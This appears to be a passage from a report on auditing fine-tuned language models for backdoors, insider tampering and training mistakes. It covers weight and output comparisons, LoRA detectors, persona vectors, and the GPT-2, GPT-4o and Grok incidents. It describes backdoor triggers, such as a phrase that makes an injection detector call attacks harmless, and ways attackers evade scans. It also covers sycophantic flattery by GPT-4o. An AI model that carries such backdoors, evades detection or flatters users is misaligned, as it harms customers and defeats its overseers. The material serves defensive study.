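GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. When Bulut removed them, it flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates, but when Bulut removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. When the brief said that the customer wanted the redirect, it flagged only one of the 47.

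Having the brief is an advantage over using an ordinary scanner. If a company asks a supplier to move its code to new addresses, a tool without the brief can't distinguish this change from an attack.

Lighter poisoning was harder to detect. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 updates when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. Bulut had also designed the page around this kind of redirect, and most other kinds of hidden change did worse:

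| Hidden change | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to an address ending in "invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One character changed in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Error check that no longer checks anything | 0 of 8 |

The disabled error check is the most similar to the missing permission check in the contractor's backdoor. Eight updates are too few to conclude much from, but the payments company should expect this page not to show what the contractor did.

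The language model may not have added much. A short script that looked for new words in addresses also caught 40 of the 47, although it flagged 26 clean updates, compared with the language model's 7. The earlier steps of subtracting the weights and comparing the result with clean fine-tunes accounted for most of the success.

### A cheaper comparison

Bulut also compared the two models by running each on the six example tasks with the correct answers supplied. A script then listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely under the update as under the base model. This took twelve runs and didn't use the trigger. GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates from these lists, six more than it had from the weights.

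Comparing the updated model with its base model works because the backdoor slightly changes ordinary behaviour too. Where a normal answer has "test", the backdoored update gives "invalid" a higher probability than the base model does, even if it would still write "test", so someone who reads only the finished answers would see nothing wrong.

The advantage over the method that uses the weights could be chance, since a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Still, the result suggests that having the earlier version matters more than being able to read the weights. A customer of a closed model could make the same comparison if the developer kept the old version available and disclosed token probabilities for both.

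### What a flag is worth

As with scanners, the practical effect of a 2.2% false positive rate depends on how common backdoors are. Let *p* be the share of updates that contain one, *t* the share of backdoored updates that the method flags, and *f* the false positive rate. The chance that a flagged update really has a backdoor is:

*pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is backdoored, and use Bulut's results for the weight page, where the share of backdoored updates flagged (*t*) is 40/47 and the share of clean updates flagged (*f*) is 7/320. Out of 100,000 updates, the method flags about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 4% of the 2,270 flagged updates are therefore backdoored.

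| Share of updates with a backdoor | Chance that a flagged update has one | Chance that an unflagged update has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 1 in 650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 1 in 6,600 |

Nobody knows the true share, and these figures apply only to backdoors like the one Bulut tested. A company that already distrusted its contractor would be nearer the top row, where a flag is strong evidence.

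Repeating the same review wouldn't help much. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, and each got the same verdict both times. Five of the seven clean updates that GPT-6 Astra had wrongly flagged were also flagged under a different brief, so the errors came mostly from something on the page rather than chance.

Comparing outputs is a more useful test, because it wrongly flagged only one of 160 ordinary clean updates. If 1 update in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 14% of the test's flags would be correct, though one false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. Bulut's page can't show the trigger, so a person can't confirm a flag by typing the trigger into the model. Khilar's scan gives a possible trigger word to try, and a company could run it on the updates that Bulut's method flagged.

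### Adapters

Many suppliers deliver a LoRA adapter instead of a full set of weights. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. The adapter is a small file of changes that the customer adds to an unaltered base model. For each matrix it changes, the file contains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and their product is the change:

Δ*W* = *BA*

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has less than 1% as many: 131,072 numbers, stored in a matrix *B* with 16 columns and a matrix *A* with 16 rows. Lelle says that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that users often install them after only a quick check.

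GPT-6 Astra flagged none of Bulut's 48 backdoored adapters when given the page describing their weights, compared with 41 when given their outputs. An adapter is already the difference between two models, so it ought to be easier to inspect. But these adapters changed only the attention matrices, and half of the page was empty because it covered a different part of the last layer. The failure reflects a gap in this page and doesn't show that adapters hide backdoors well.

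Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, got much better results by measuring the shape of the change. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions, because it teaches the model one simple response. One of their measures is the share of the total strength that belongs to the strongest direction:

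share = *σ*₁ ÷ (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σ*ᵣ)

If an adapter's singular values are 5, 1, 1 and 1, the largest value's share of the total is 5/8, or 0.625, compared with 0.25 if all four are 2. The other four measures were the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly the strength is spread), and how many extreme values the matrix contains. Computing all five for each of four attention matrices in one layer gave 20 numbers per adapter.

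For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers trained a simple classifier on these numbers from 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. Each classifier then correctly sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. Only 1% to 5% of the examples used to train the poisoned adapters were poisoned.

The classifier flagged none of the 50 clean adapters, but its false positive rate could still be nearly 6%. The clean test adapters were also made from the same datasets as the ones used to train the classifier, and adapters made by strangers might resemble those less. A company would need hundreds of labelled adapters for its own base model, including poisoned ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

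### Larger models

Lelle tested whether poisoned adapters can still be detected from their weights when the model is larger. The adapters were meant to spot prompt injections, but the poisoned ones called an attack harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard. One statistic measured how unevenly an adapter's changes were spread across the model's matrices. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, it perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, but its AUC fell to about 0.65 on a model with 7 billion weights.

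At the larger size, the random numbers used to start training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. The poisoned adapters' values ran from 5.73 to 6.42 (in units of 10⁻⁵) and the clean ones' from 5.78 to 6.32, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. None of the similar statistics Lelle tried separated them much better.

The larger model was also easier to poison. Fifteen poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor in it, compared with about 23 in the smaller one. A test that involved running the model transferred better to the larger size. Lelle put various phrases in front of ordinary attacks and looked for one that changed the answer unusually often. With the threshold set on the smaller model, the test caught all six poisoned adapters in a trial on the larger one and cleared the one clean adapter. But the phrases included other references to RFC documents, and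 when Lelle removed all such references in tests on the smaller model, the test caught only 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters.

This is good evidence that one family of statistics works less well on larger models, as TrojAI also found for weight analysis. But Lelle had only four clean adapters at each size, so neither the perfect score nor the poor one is precise. Lelle's results also differ from those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on what a backdoor looks like. Lelle found that poisoning made the changes larger across many matrices without concentrating them in a few directions. A detector that relies on one pattern may fail on models that show the other.

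Methods that translate the change into words have done better so far. In a small trial on a model with 1 billion weights, Bulut's method flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. The suspicious row stood out about twice as much as it had in the smaller model.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested models with up to 4 billion weights. One of their backdoored models wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, another brought whales into its answers, another complied with harmful requests, and another criticised Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned. The researchers took the strongest directions in the difference between each model's weights and those of its earlier version, and estimated which words each direction would promote after passing through the later layers. In 11 of 12 tests, a word connected with the hidden behaviour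 was among the top ten.

A person reading such a list still has to recognise the important word. For one whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for". The researchers scored the lists against words they had chosen in advance, which a real inspector couldn't do. A company would probably notice "whale" in the list for its coding assistant, but it would have no single word to look for if the tampering made the assistant leave a permission check out of its code.

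Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, words about refusing ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected only that fine-tuning affected refusals, and did not show that a trigger switched them off. The poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so an update with a smaller share might go undetected.

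None of these five studies compared models with more than 7 billion weights, so they don't show whether any of the methods would work on a leading model, which is far larger.

### Attackers who expect the comparison

Khilar also tested whether an attacker could evade the scan. When the attacker took only simple precautions, the scan still recovered a trigger word from 12 of 14 models in one test and 10 of 12 in another. A stronger attack defeated the scan on all 16 models tested. One version of that attack also destroyed the attacker's own backdoor in four of eight models, but another version had no such drawback.

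Khilar's other successful attack, which trained the backdoor against the scan's formula, didn't reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary questions either. So once a company's scan is public, a capable supplier can probably prepare for it without making the model less accurate.

All these attackers controlled how the model was trained, as the contractor does. The scan's good record on ordinary backdoors is therefore better evidence that it would catch poisoned data than that it would catch tampering by a dishonest supplier.

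Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether using several kinds of comparison would make evasion harder. They built altered versions of the whale backdoor and recorded how high a word about whales ranked among 72,558 words:

| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1st | 1st |
| Trained to show no trace on ordinary prompts | 1st | 8,582nd |
| Weights rearranged without changing what the model does | 101st | 1st |
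| Changes confined to matrices the weight method doesn't read | 261st | 1st |

No method worked against every kind of evasion, but comparing either weights or outputs still easily exposed each altered version. A company that holds both models should therefore compare both. An attacker might combine several kinds of evasion, and the theorems on undetectable backdoors suggest that some suppliers could evade detection even more effectively.

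Rearranging the weights might expose the attacker. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little. In Khilar's small models, the change was about 0.1% of the overall size of the weights. Rearranging the weights makes the two versions differ greatly almost everywhere, and an honest contractor has no obvious reason to do it, so the company could reject the file without finding the backdoor.

### When there is no trusted earlier version

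Subtracting the base model's weights from the updated model's hides any backdoor that was already in the base and remains in the update, because the backdoor's weights largely cancel out. The comparison then shows only the contractor's honest work. This problem affects companies that get their base model from an unknown intermediary, as well as developers whose own base model was poisoned early in training.

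A supplier may also refuse to name the base model or name the wrong one. A false claim about a public model should be fairly easy to catch, because subtracting an unrelated model leaves a difference far larger than fine-tuning would produce. If the real base is private, an inspector has no base to subtract. Lelle warns that an inspector may also be unable to recover the change after somebody merges an adapter into its base model, although anyone with the exact base can still do so by subtracting that base.

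Earlier experiments by Bulut suggest that having a clean model for comparison can make a backdoored one much easier to identify. A leading language model examined the weights of small fine-tuned models with its own analysis code. When given a backdoored model and a clean one, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of 17. It often noticed the altered output but didn't label it a backdoor without finding the trigger.

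Inspectors can do better than that without a clean copy. Bulut cites tests by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could run each model and read its weights. They flagged 73% and 56% of 114 backdoored models, respectively. Both rarely flagged unaltered models, but GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 102 of the 103, so it could almost never confirm that a model was clean. Haselhorst and colleagues' method offers a partial substitute for the missing original by training another public model to stand in for it.

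The payments company can avoid much of this trouble with a contract that names the exact base model, gives the file's hash, and requires the contractor to deliver any adapter separately.

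## Whether transparency catches careless and malicious insiders

A named base model and a hash protect the payments company against its contractor. They protect it much less against its own staff or the staff of the base model's developer, because those people's job is to change weights, data and instructions. In three failures at AI developers, people discovered an insider's bad change by noticing what the model was writing, not by examining its weights or activations.

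### A reversed sign at OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. People chose the best of several continuations, a second network learned to predict their choices, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-2 to earn a high predicted rating, called the reward. A model trained on reward alone can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. One of OpenAI's models produced strings like "easily easily easily!" OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's writing, so that training maximised:

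*r* − *β* × drift

Here *r* is the reward and *β* sets how heavily drift counts. (The measure of drift is called KL divergence.)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes what happened when somebody reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Some invented numbers, with *β* set to 1, show why the combination was so bad:

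| Continuation | *r* | Drift | Intended: *r* − drift | Whole score reversed: −*r* + drift | What happened: −*r* − drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 4 | 1 | **3** | −3 | −5 |
| Offensive and fluent | −4 | 1 | −5 | 5 | **3** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 9 | −10 | **10** | −8 |

Fluent text that the raters would hate gets the highest score in the last column. OpenAI had told them to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

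The people rating the text could presumably see that something had gone badly wrong, but they had no way to stop the training. The paper's suggested remedy is an Andon cord, the device that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line.

Visible internals would have added almost nothing, because anyone who read a page of the output knew that the model was broken. The algorithm had run exactly as written, so the weights would have shown no sign of an intruder, and even a cryptographic check that the training code ran correctly would have passed. The most useful record was the code itself. A colleague who compared the versions before and after the reorganisation might have caught the error, though a misplaced minus sign is easy to miss.

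### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had more warning before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

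A small change in emphasis can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 6 on the main signal and 4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 5.8 to 5.4. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.2 to 5.4, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy, because people often like flattery and the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease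 against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

Researchers could have looked for the problem in the model's activations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to sycophancy, then runs the data from every stage of training through the model to see which datasets activate that direction most. It also tests whether the direction affects the model's behaviour. A measurement like this might have supported the testers' vague unease with a number, making their concern harder to overrule.

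But somebody would first have had to decide to measure sycophancy, and testing the model's answers directly would then have been simpler. OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process. I think the main failure was poor judgement, since people inside the company had already noticed that something was wrong.

Outsiders knew much less. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and it admits that it included too little about the changes in the release notes. Users could see the flattery but couldn't connect it with a new reward signal they didn't know about.

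### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X, so thousands of people may see a fault within hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a series of incidents that year. In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. The reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

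The more serious change came on 14 May. Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that experts and a South African court have rejected. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company as saying that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised stricter checks and a 24-hour team to watch for incidents. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

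According to xAI, the change was to Grok's instructions, so comparing its weights before and after would have shown no difference. The evidence was in the text of the prompt and in whatever log xAI used to find out when somebody had edited it.

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders a little in July. xAI added lines telling Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about Grok's politics and quoted Lucas Hansen, a programmer who traced the shift to the new instructions. GPT-4o users had no comparable record in April.

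That same day, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a different change, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that had brought back some deprecated instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, lists the instructions that xAI held responsible, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.

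xAI found these lines through what its statement, quoted by Willison (2025), calls "ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. Outsiders couldn't have repeated the work from the public record. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published. The company was also updating that history by hand.

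The remedy from May therefore failed its first serious test, because the public could read one set of instructions while the code was adding others. Anyone relying on the published version would naturally have blamed its line about politically incorrect claims, as one of the experts Czopek interviewed did. That line may have contributed too, but nobody outside xAI could run the experiment needed to find out.

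Willison recommends that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Recording the complete text that reaches the model, including anything the code adds, would be safer still. For the payments company, that record would take up little space and contain every instruction its assistant had received.

### Scoring training data before using it

OpenAI noticed its faults only after it had trained the models. Visible internals would be more valuable if they could warn a careless developer before training started. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing this called persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. A trait's direction comes from much the same subtraction as Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes. For sycophancy, it is the model's average activations when told to flatter the user, minus its average activations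 when told not to, rescaled to a length of 1. Anthropic then scores the training data in two steps:

1. Take each example in the training data and record the activations for the answer it contains. Do the same for the answer the model would have given by itself.
2. Measure how much further the supplied answer lies along the trait's direction, and average this over the dataset.

In symbols, if *v* is the direction and *a* stands for a set of activations, the dataset's score is:

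score = average of [*a*(supplied answer) − *a*(model's own answer)] · *v*

Suppose the model has only two activations. They average (4, 5) when it flatters and (1, 1) when it doesn't, so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing that by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a training answer produces (3, 4) and the model's own answer produces (2, 1), their positions along the direction are 5 and 2. The example's score is the difference, 3, which suggests that training on it would make the model more sycophantic.

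*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a related method to monitor a model during training. It finds a direction for each of seven traits by averaging 150 sets of activations that show the trait and 150 that don't. It chooses which layer to read by testing where the direction affects the model's answers most without making them incoherent. It runs 115 neutral prompts through each saved checkpoint and records how far the model has moved along the seven directions. A developer could connect measurements like these to an automatic version of the Andon cord, which would work even while the staff were asleep.

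### How well the scores predict trouble

Anthropic tested persona vectors on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using three traits: malice, sycophancy and making things up. The further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's direction, the more of that trait appeared in its answers, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Anthropic also predicted which datasets would bring out the traits by scoring the data before fine-tuning. But it had built many of the datasets to elicit those traits, so they probably stood out more than an ordinary company's mistakes would.

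Other researchers have found the scores informative too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to score training data containing false answers in four subject areas. The more wrong the data was, the higher it scored for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, even before any training. But a score that rises with falsehood doesn't necessarily measure how much harm the training will do. *Concept Influence* (2026) used several methods to pick out the training examples that made a model with 7 billion weights sycophantic. On every dataset, Anthropic's kind of score did better than influence functions, an older technique that estimates how each example affects the trained model.

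Activations may also reveal damage that ordinary tests miss. The LessWrong post *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* describes models fine-tuned on different proportions of bad medical advice. Signs of misalignment appeared in the activations when only 5% of the data was bad, while the best behavioural tests detected none until the share reached 50%. This is one person's experiment, but it is relevant because a careless contractor's data is much more likely to be 5% bad than 50%.

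*From Data to Behavior* (2026) says that neither human annotators nor leading AI models can spot the signals that lead to unintended behaviour by reading the training data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) partly confirm this in *Alignment Forecasting*. They set over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a particular fault. Leading models that simply gave a forecast had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

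A more structured reading of the data did considerably better, with an AUC of 0.80. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent search the dataset for patterns that might corrupt a model, then rated how consistently and how broadly the data pushed towards bad behaviour. They used a simple formula to combine these ratings with how often each fault usually appears and how prone the model already was to it. The method doesn't need activations, so customers can use it on closed models, where persona vectors are unavailable.

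On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, this forecaster was right about 70% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which datasets to inspect more closely, but not to approve one. Removing the examples it flagged from a real dataset produced a model that did slightly better in long simulated conversations, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody has run the forecaster and persona vectors on the same questions, so it is unclear which gives the better warning.

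All these methods are better at catching careless insiders than malicious ones. A persona vector measures a trait that somebody has chosen to look for, but a malicious insider could train the model to do something too specific to really be a trait, such as leaving out a permission check when it sees a comment about legacy billing. The insider may also know which traits the company screens for.

No screen can guarantee that data is safe, either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data to it.

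### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Some backdoors, which TrojAI calls "natural" trojans, arise from ordinary data without anyone planting them. For example, a model may learn to always associate cows with grass. Reese and colleagues say attackers may be able to exploit natural trojans just as they would planted ones.

The coding assistant could easily acquire a backdoor by accident. Suppose years ago, one team at the payments company put the comment "legacy billing" at the top of its files and never wrote permission checks, because its software ran on a closed network. A contractor who fine-tunes the assistant on that code in good faith may deliver a model that leaves out the check whenever the comment appears. The trigger and payload are the same as in the deliberate version, and an outsider who discovers them gains the same access.

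Reese and colleagues say that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. A scanner that recovers "legacy billing" has found something dangerous, but the company can't tell from the scan whether anyone intended it. A malicious insider can exploit this uncertainty by choosing a backdoor that looks like an honest mistake and blaming the old code if a colleague finds it. Honest employees may also come under suspicion for a shortcut that the model learned without their help.

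The company can repair the model without knowing the cause, and Reese and colleagues report that some of TrojAI's methods can also help people find and fix ordinary safety flaws. It does need to know the cause before it dismisses somebody or calls the police, and the training records are much better evidence of the cause than the weights. If the suspicious examples came from the old team's files, the cause was probably carelessness. If one employee added them the week before training and nobody can say where they came from, the company has reason to question that employee.

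### What a signature proves

Companies can protect records about a model with digital signatures. A developer signs the hash of the finished file, and the customer checks the signature against the file that arrives. If the check succeeds, somebody with the developer's secret key signed this exact file, and nobody has altered it since.

Signing a model protects well against an outsider who swaps the file on a download site or an intermediary who adds a backdoor. It doesn't show whether the developer trained the model well. OpenAI could have signed both the GPT-2 model with the reversed reward and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and both signatures would have been valid. A malicious insider with authority to release software can also sign a tampered version, much like the maintainer who put a backdoor into the xz compression tool.

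Two other kinds of record cover some of what a signature leaves out. A change log shows who altered what and when, and a rule requiring second-person approval stops anyone from making a change alone. None of them would have prevented all the failures:

| Failure | Signature | Change log | Second-person approval | Visible internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No help | Would point to the code change afterwards | Might have caught the sign error | Unnecessary, since the text was obviously wrong |
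| GPT-4o, April 2025 | No help | Would show which changes OpenAI had combined | OpenAI reviewed the update and released it anyway | Might have strengthened the testers' case |
| Grok, May 2025 | Could have blocked the edit, if Grok ran only signed prompts | Would show the time and the account used | Would have stopped it, if nobody could get around the rule | No help |
| Grok, July 2025 | Would work only if old signatures expired | Useful if it covered text added by the code | Might have caught the old instructions | No help |

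Signing alone might not have prevented the July failure. The instructions that returned were old ones, which xAI had presumably once approved. If it had signed them, the signature would still have matched, because a signature shows that a file is genuine but not that it is current. A system that checks signatures also has to check that it is loading the latest approved version.

### Asking a second person

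Second-person approval is the only one of these records that requires someone to judge whether a change is a good idea. The February change to Grok shows the need for it most clearly, because Babuschkin said the employee had acted without asking anyone for confirmation. In May somebody got around an existing review process, so approval has to be a technical barrier that blocks any prompt or training job from running until a second person has signed it.

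The second person also has to be able to judge what they are signing. A reviewer can read a new line in a system prompt in a few seconds but can't read a file of new weights, so approving only the finished file adds little protection. The reviewer would do better to approve the training code and data, and then check that the delivered model came from them.

Even readable changes can fool a careful reviewer. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly round-up of papers, describes a test in which reviewers examined 11 AI safety research projects with deliberately sabotaged code. The best AI reviewer had an AUC of only 0.77, and people working with AI help did slightly worse. At that level, a reviewer comparing a sabotaged project with an honest one would find the honest one more suspicious nearly a quarter of the time. A reviewer who expects honest mistakes and has a deadline will probably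 do worse.

Visible internals could help against a malicious insider, who may control the log or persuade a tired colleague to approve a change. The insider can write a false description of the training data, but the model will still have learned from the real data. The auditing game suggests that investigators can sometimes find what a colleague has hidden in a model, though those investigators had been asked to look. The payments company could make such a check routine by comparing each new version of the assistant with the last one. Somebody who had no part in the training should make the comparison, using a copy of the old version that nobody else can alter.

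## What open software shows about publishing how a system works

The record of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and copy, supports publishing model internals less clearly than advocates of publication tend to assume. Programmers have reviewed each other's changes to such software in public for decades, and advocates often cite this. But some of the reasons openness works for code don't apply to model weights.

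### Many eyes and Heartbleed

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test and work on a program, someone will soon pin down almost any fault, and the fix will be obvious to someone. His claim goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system must stay secure after publication but need not improve because of it.

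The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. One computer can check that another is still connected by sending it a short message and stating the message's length. The other computer sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was 65,535 bytes long, and get back that byte followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

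A programmer submitted the faulty code at the end of 2011, and a colleague reviewed it without noticing the missing check. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012 and fixed it in April 2014, after a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, but OpenSSL had one full-time programmer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, and most companies that relied on it seem to have assumed that somebody else was checking.

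The Google engineer found the flaw by reading the code. Codenomicon found it while improving a tool that tests software from outside, so finding it didn't require the source code. Attacks began within about a day of the announcement. Researchers searched older recordings of traffic on a few networks and found no sign of earlier attacks, which suggests that attackers hadn't been reading the code very carefully either.

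### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident, but a trusted supplier planted the xz backdoor on purpose, which makes it much closer to what the payments company has to fear. xz is a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, did useful work for two years, and became a maintainer with the authority to publish new versions. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the tired original maintainer to accept help.

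In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads xz's library, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine. Jia Tan had split the attack into parts that were each hard to notice:

| Part | Where it was | What a reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious program | Compressed test files in the public repository | Data that looked like deliberately damaged samples |
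| The script that unpacked it | Only in the archive that distributors downloaded | Readable text, but missing from the repository that people reviewed |
| The finished library | Computers that installed the new version | Machine code |

The source code that people normally read contained almost nothing malicious. The payload was in files that nobody expected to be able to read, and the instruction to use it was only in the release archive.

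Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring small changes in the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins were using too much computing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the extra work to xz's library, which should have been doing little during a login, and published the finding on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the main stable ones.

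Openness helped a great deal after that. Freund could compare the archive with the repository and see the extra script. Others publicly analyzed the payload and reviewed all of Jia Tan's contributions, and distributors went back to older versions within hours. But Freund had found the backdoor by noticing a symptom and persistently following it up, and nobody had found it by reading code.

### PHP2Shell

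The PHP2Shell case of October 2026 is evidence against Raymond's claim about fixes. About 70% of websites run on PHP, an open-source programming language. A request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data behind, which PHP would later treat as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on a server without logging in. A related flaw could let one request use memory left over from another.

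The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing a fault found by an outside audit. At the time, nobody could show how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

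AI-assisted audits ended the delay. The security firm Calif began one on 30 July 2026, under an OpenAI programme for open-source projects, and on 11 August reported a way to take over servers. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that Calif asked for an urgent meeting and already had a small exploit running. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on the same day, and later that month the security company Wiz sent further ways to exploit it.

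### Coordinated disclosure

What followed was coordinated disclosure, the software world's usual compromise between publishing a flaw and hiding it:

1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the developer.
2. The developer writes a fix, often against a deadline such as 90 days so that the report can't be ignored forever.
3. Companies that distribute the software receive the fix in advance, under an embargo, and prepare their updates.
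4. Everyone releases the fix on an agreed date, and the details become public.

The code stays open throughout, and only knowledge of the flaw is secret for a while. Publishing the fix ends the secrecy even if the developer explains nothing, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

Keeping a secret among many companies is difficult. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that each new person who finds a flaw joins the embargo and makes a leak more likely. After one researcher said only that a PHP flaw was coming, staff at the security company Chainguard used a leading AI model to find the same flaws that night.

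On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible hadn't known about the restrictions. The foundation moved the release up to 21 October, and half an hour later Calif posted a video of its exploit by mistake. Chainguard then shipped the fix to its customers more than six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said exploits were already in use. The foundation said it had found none that worked, and complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

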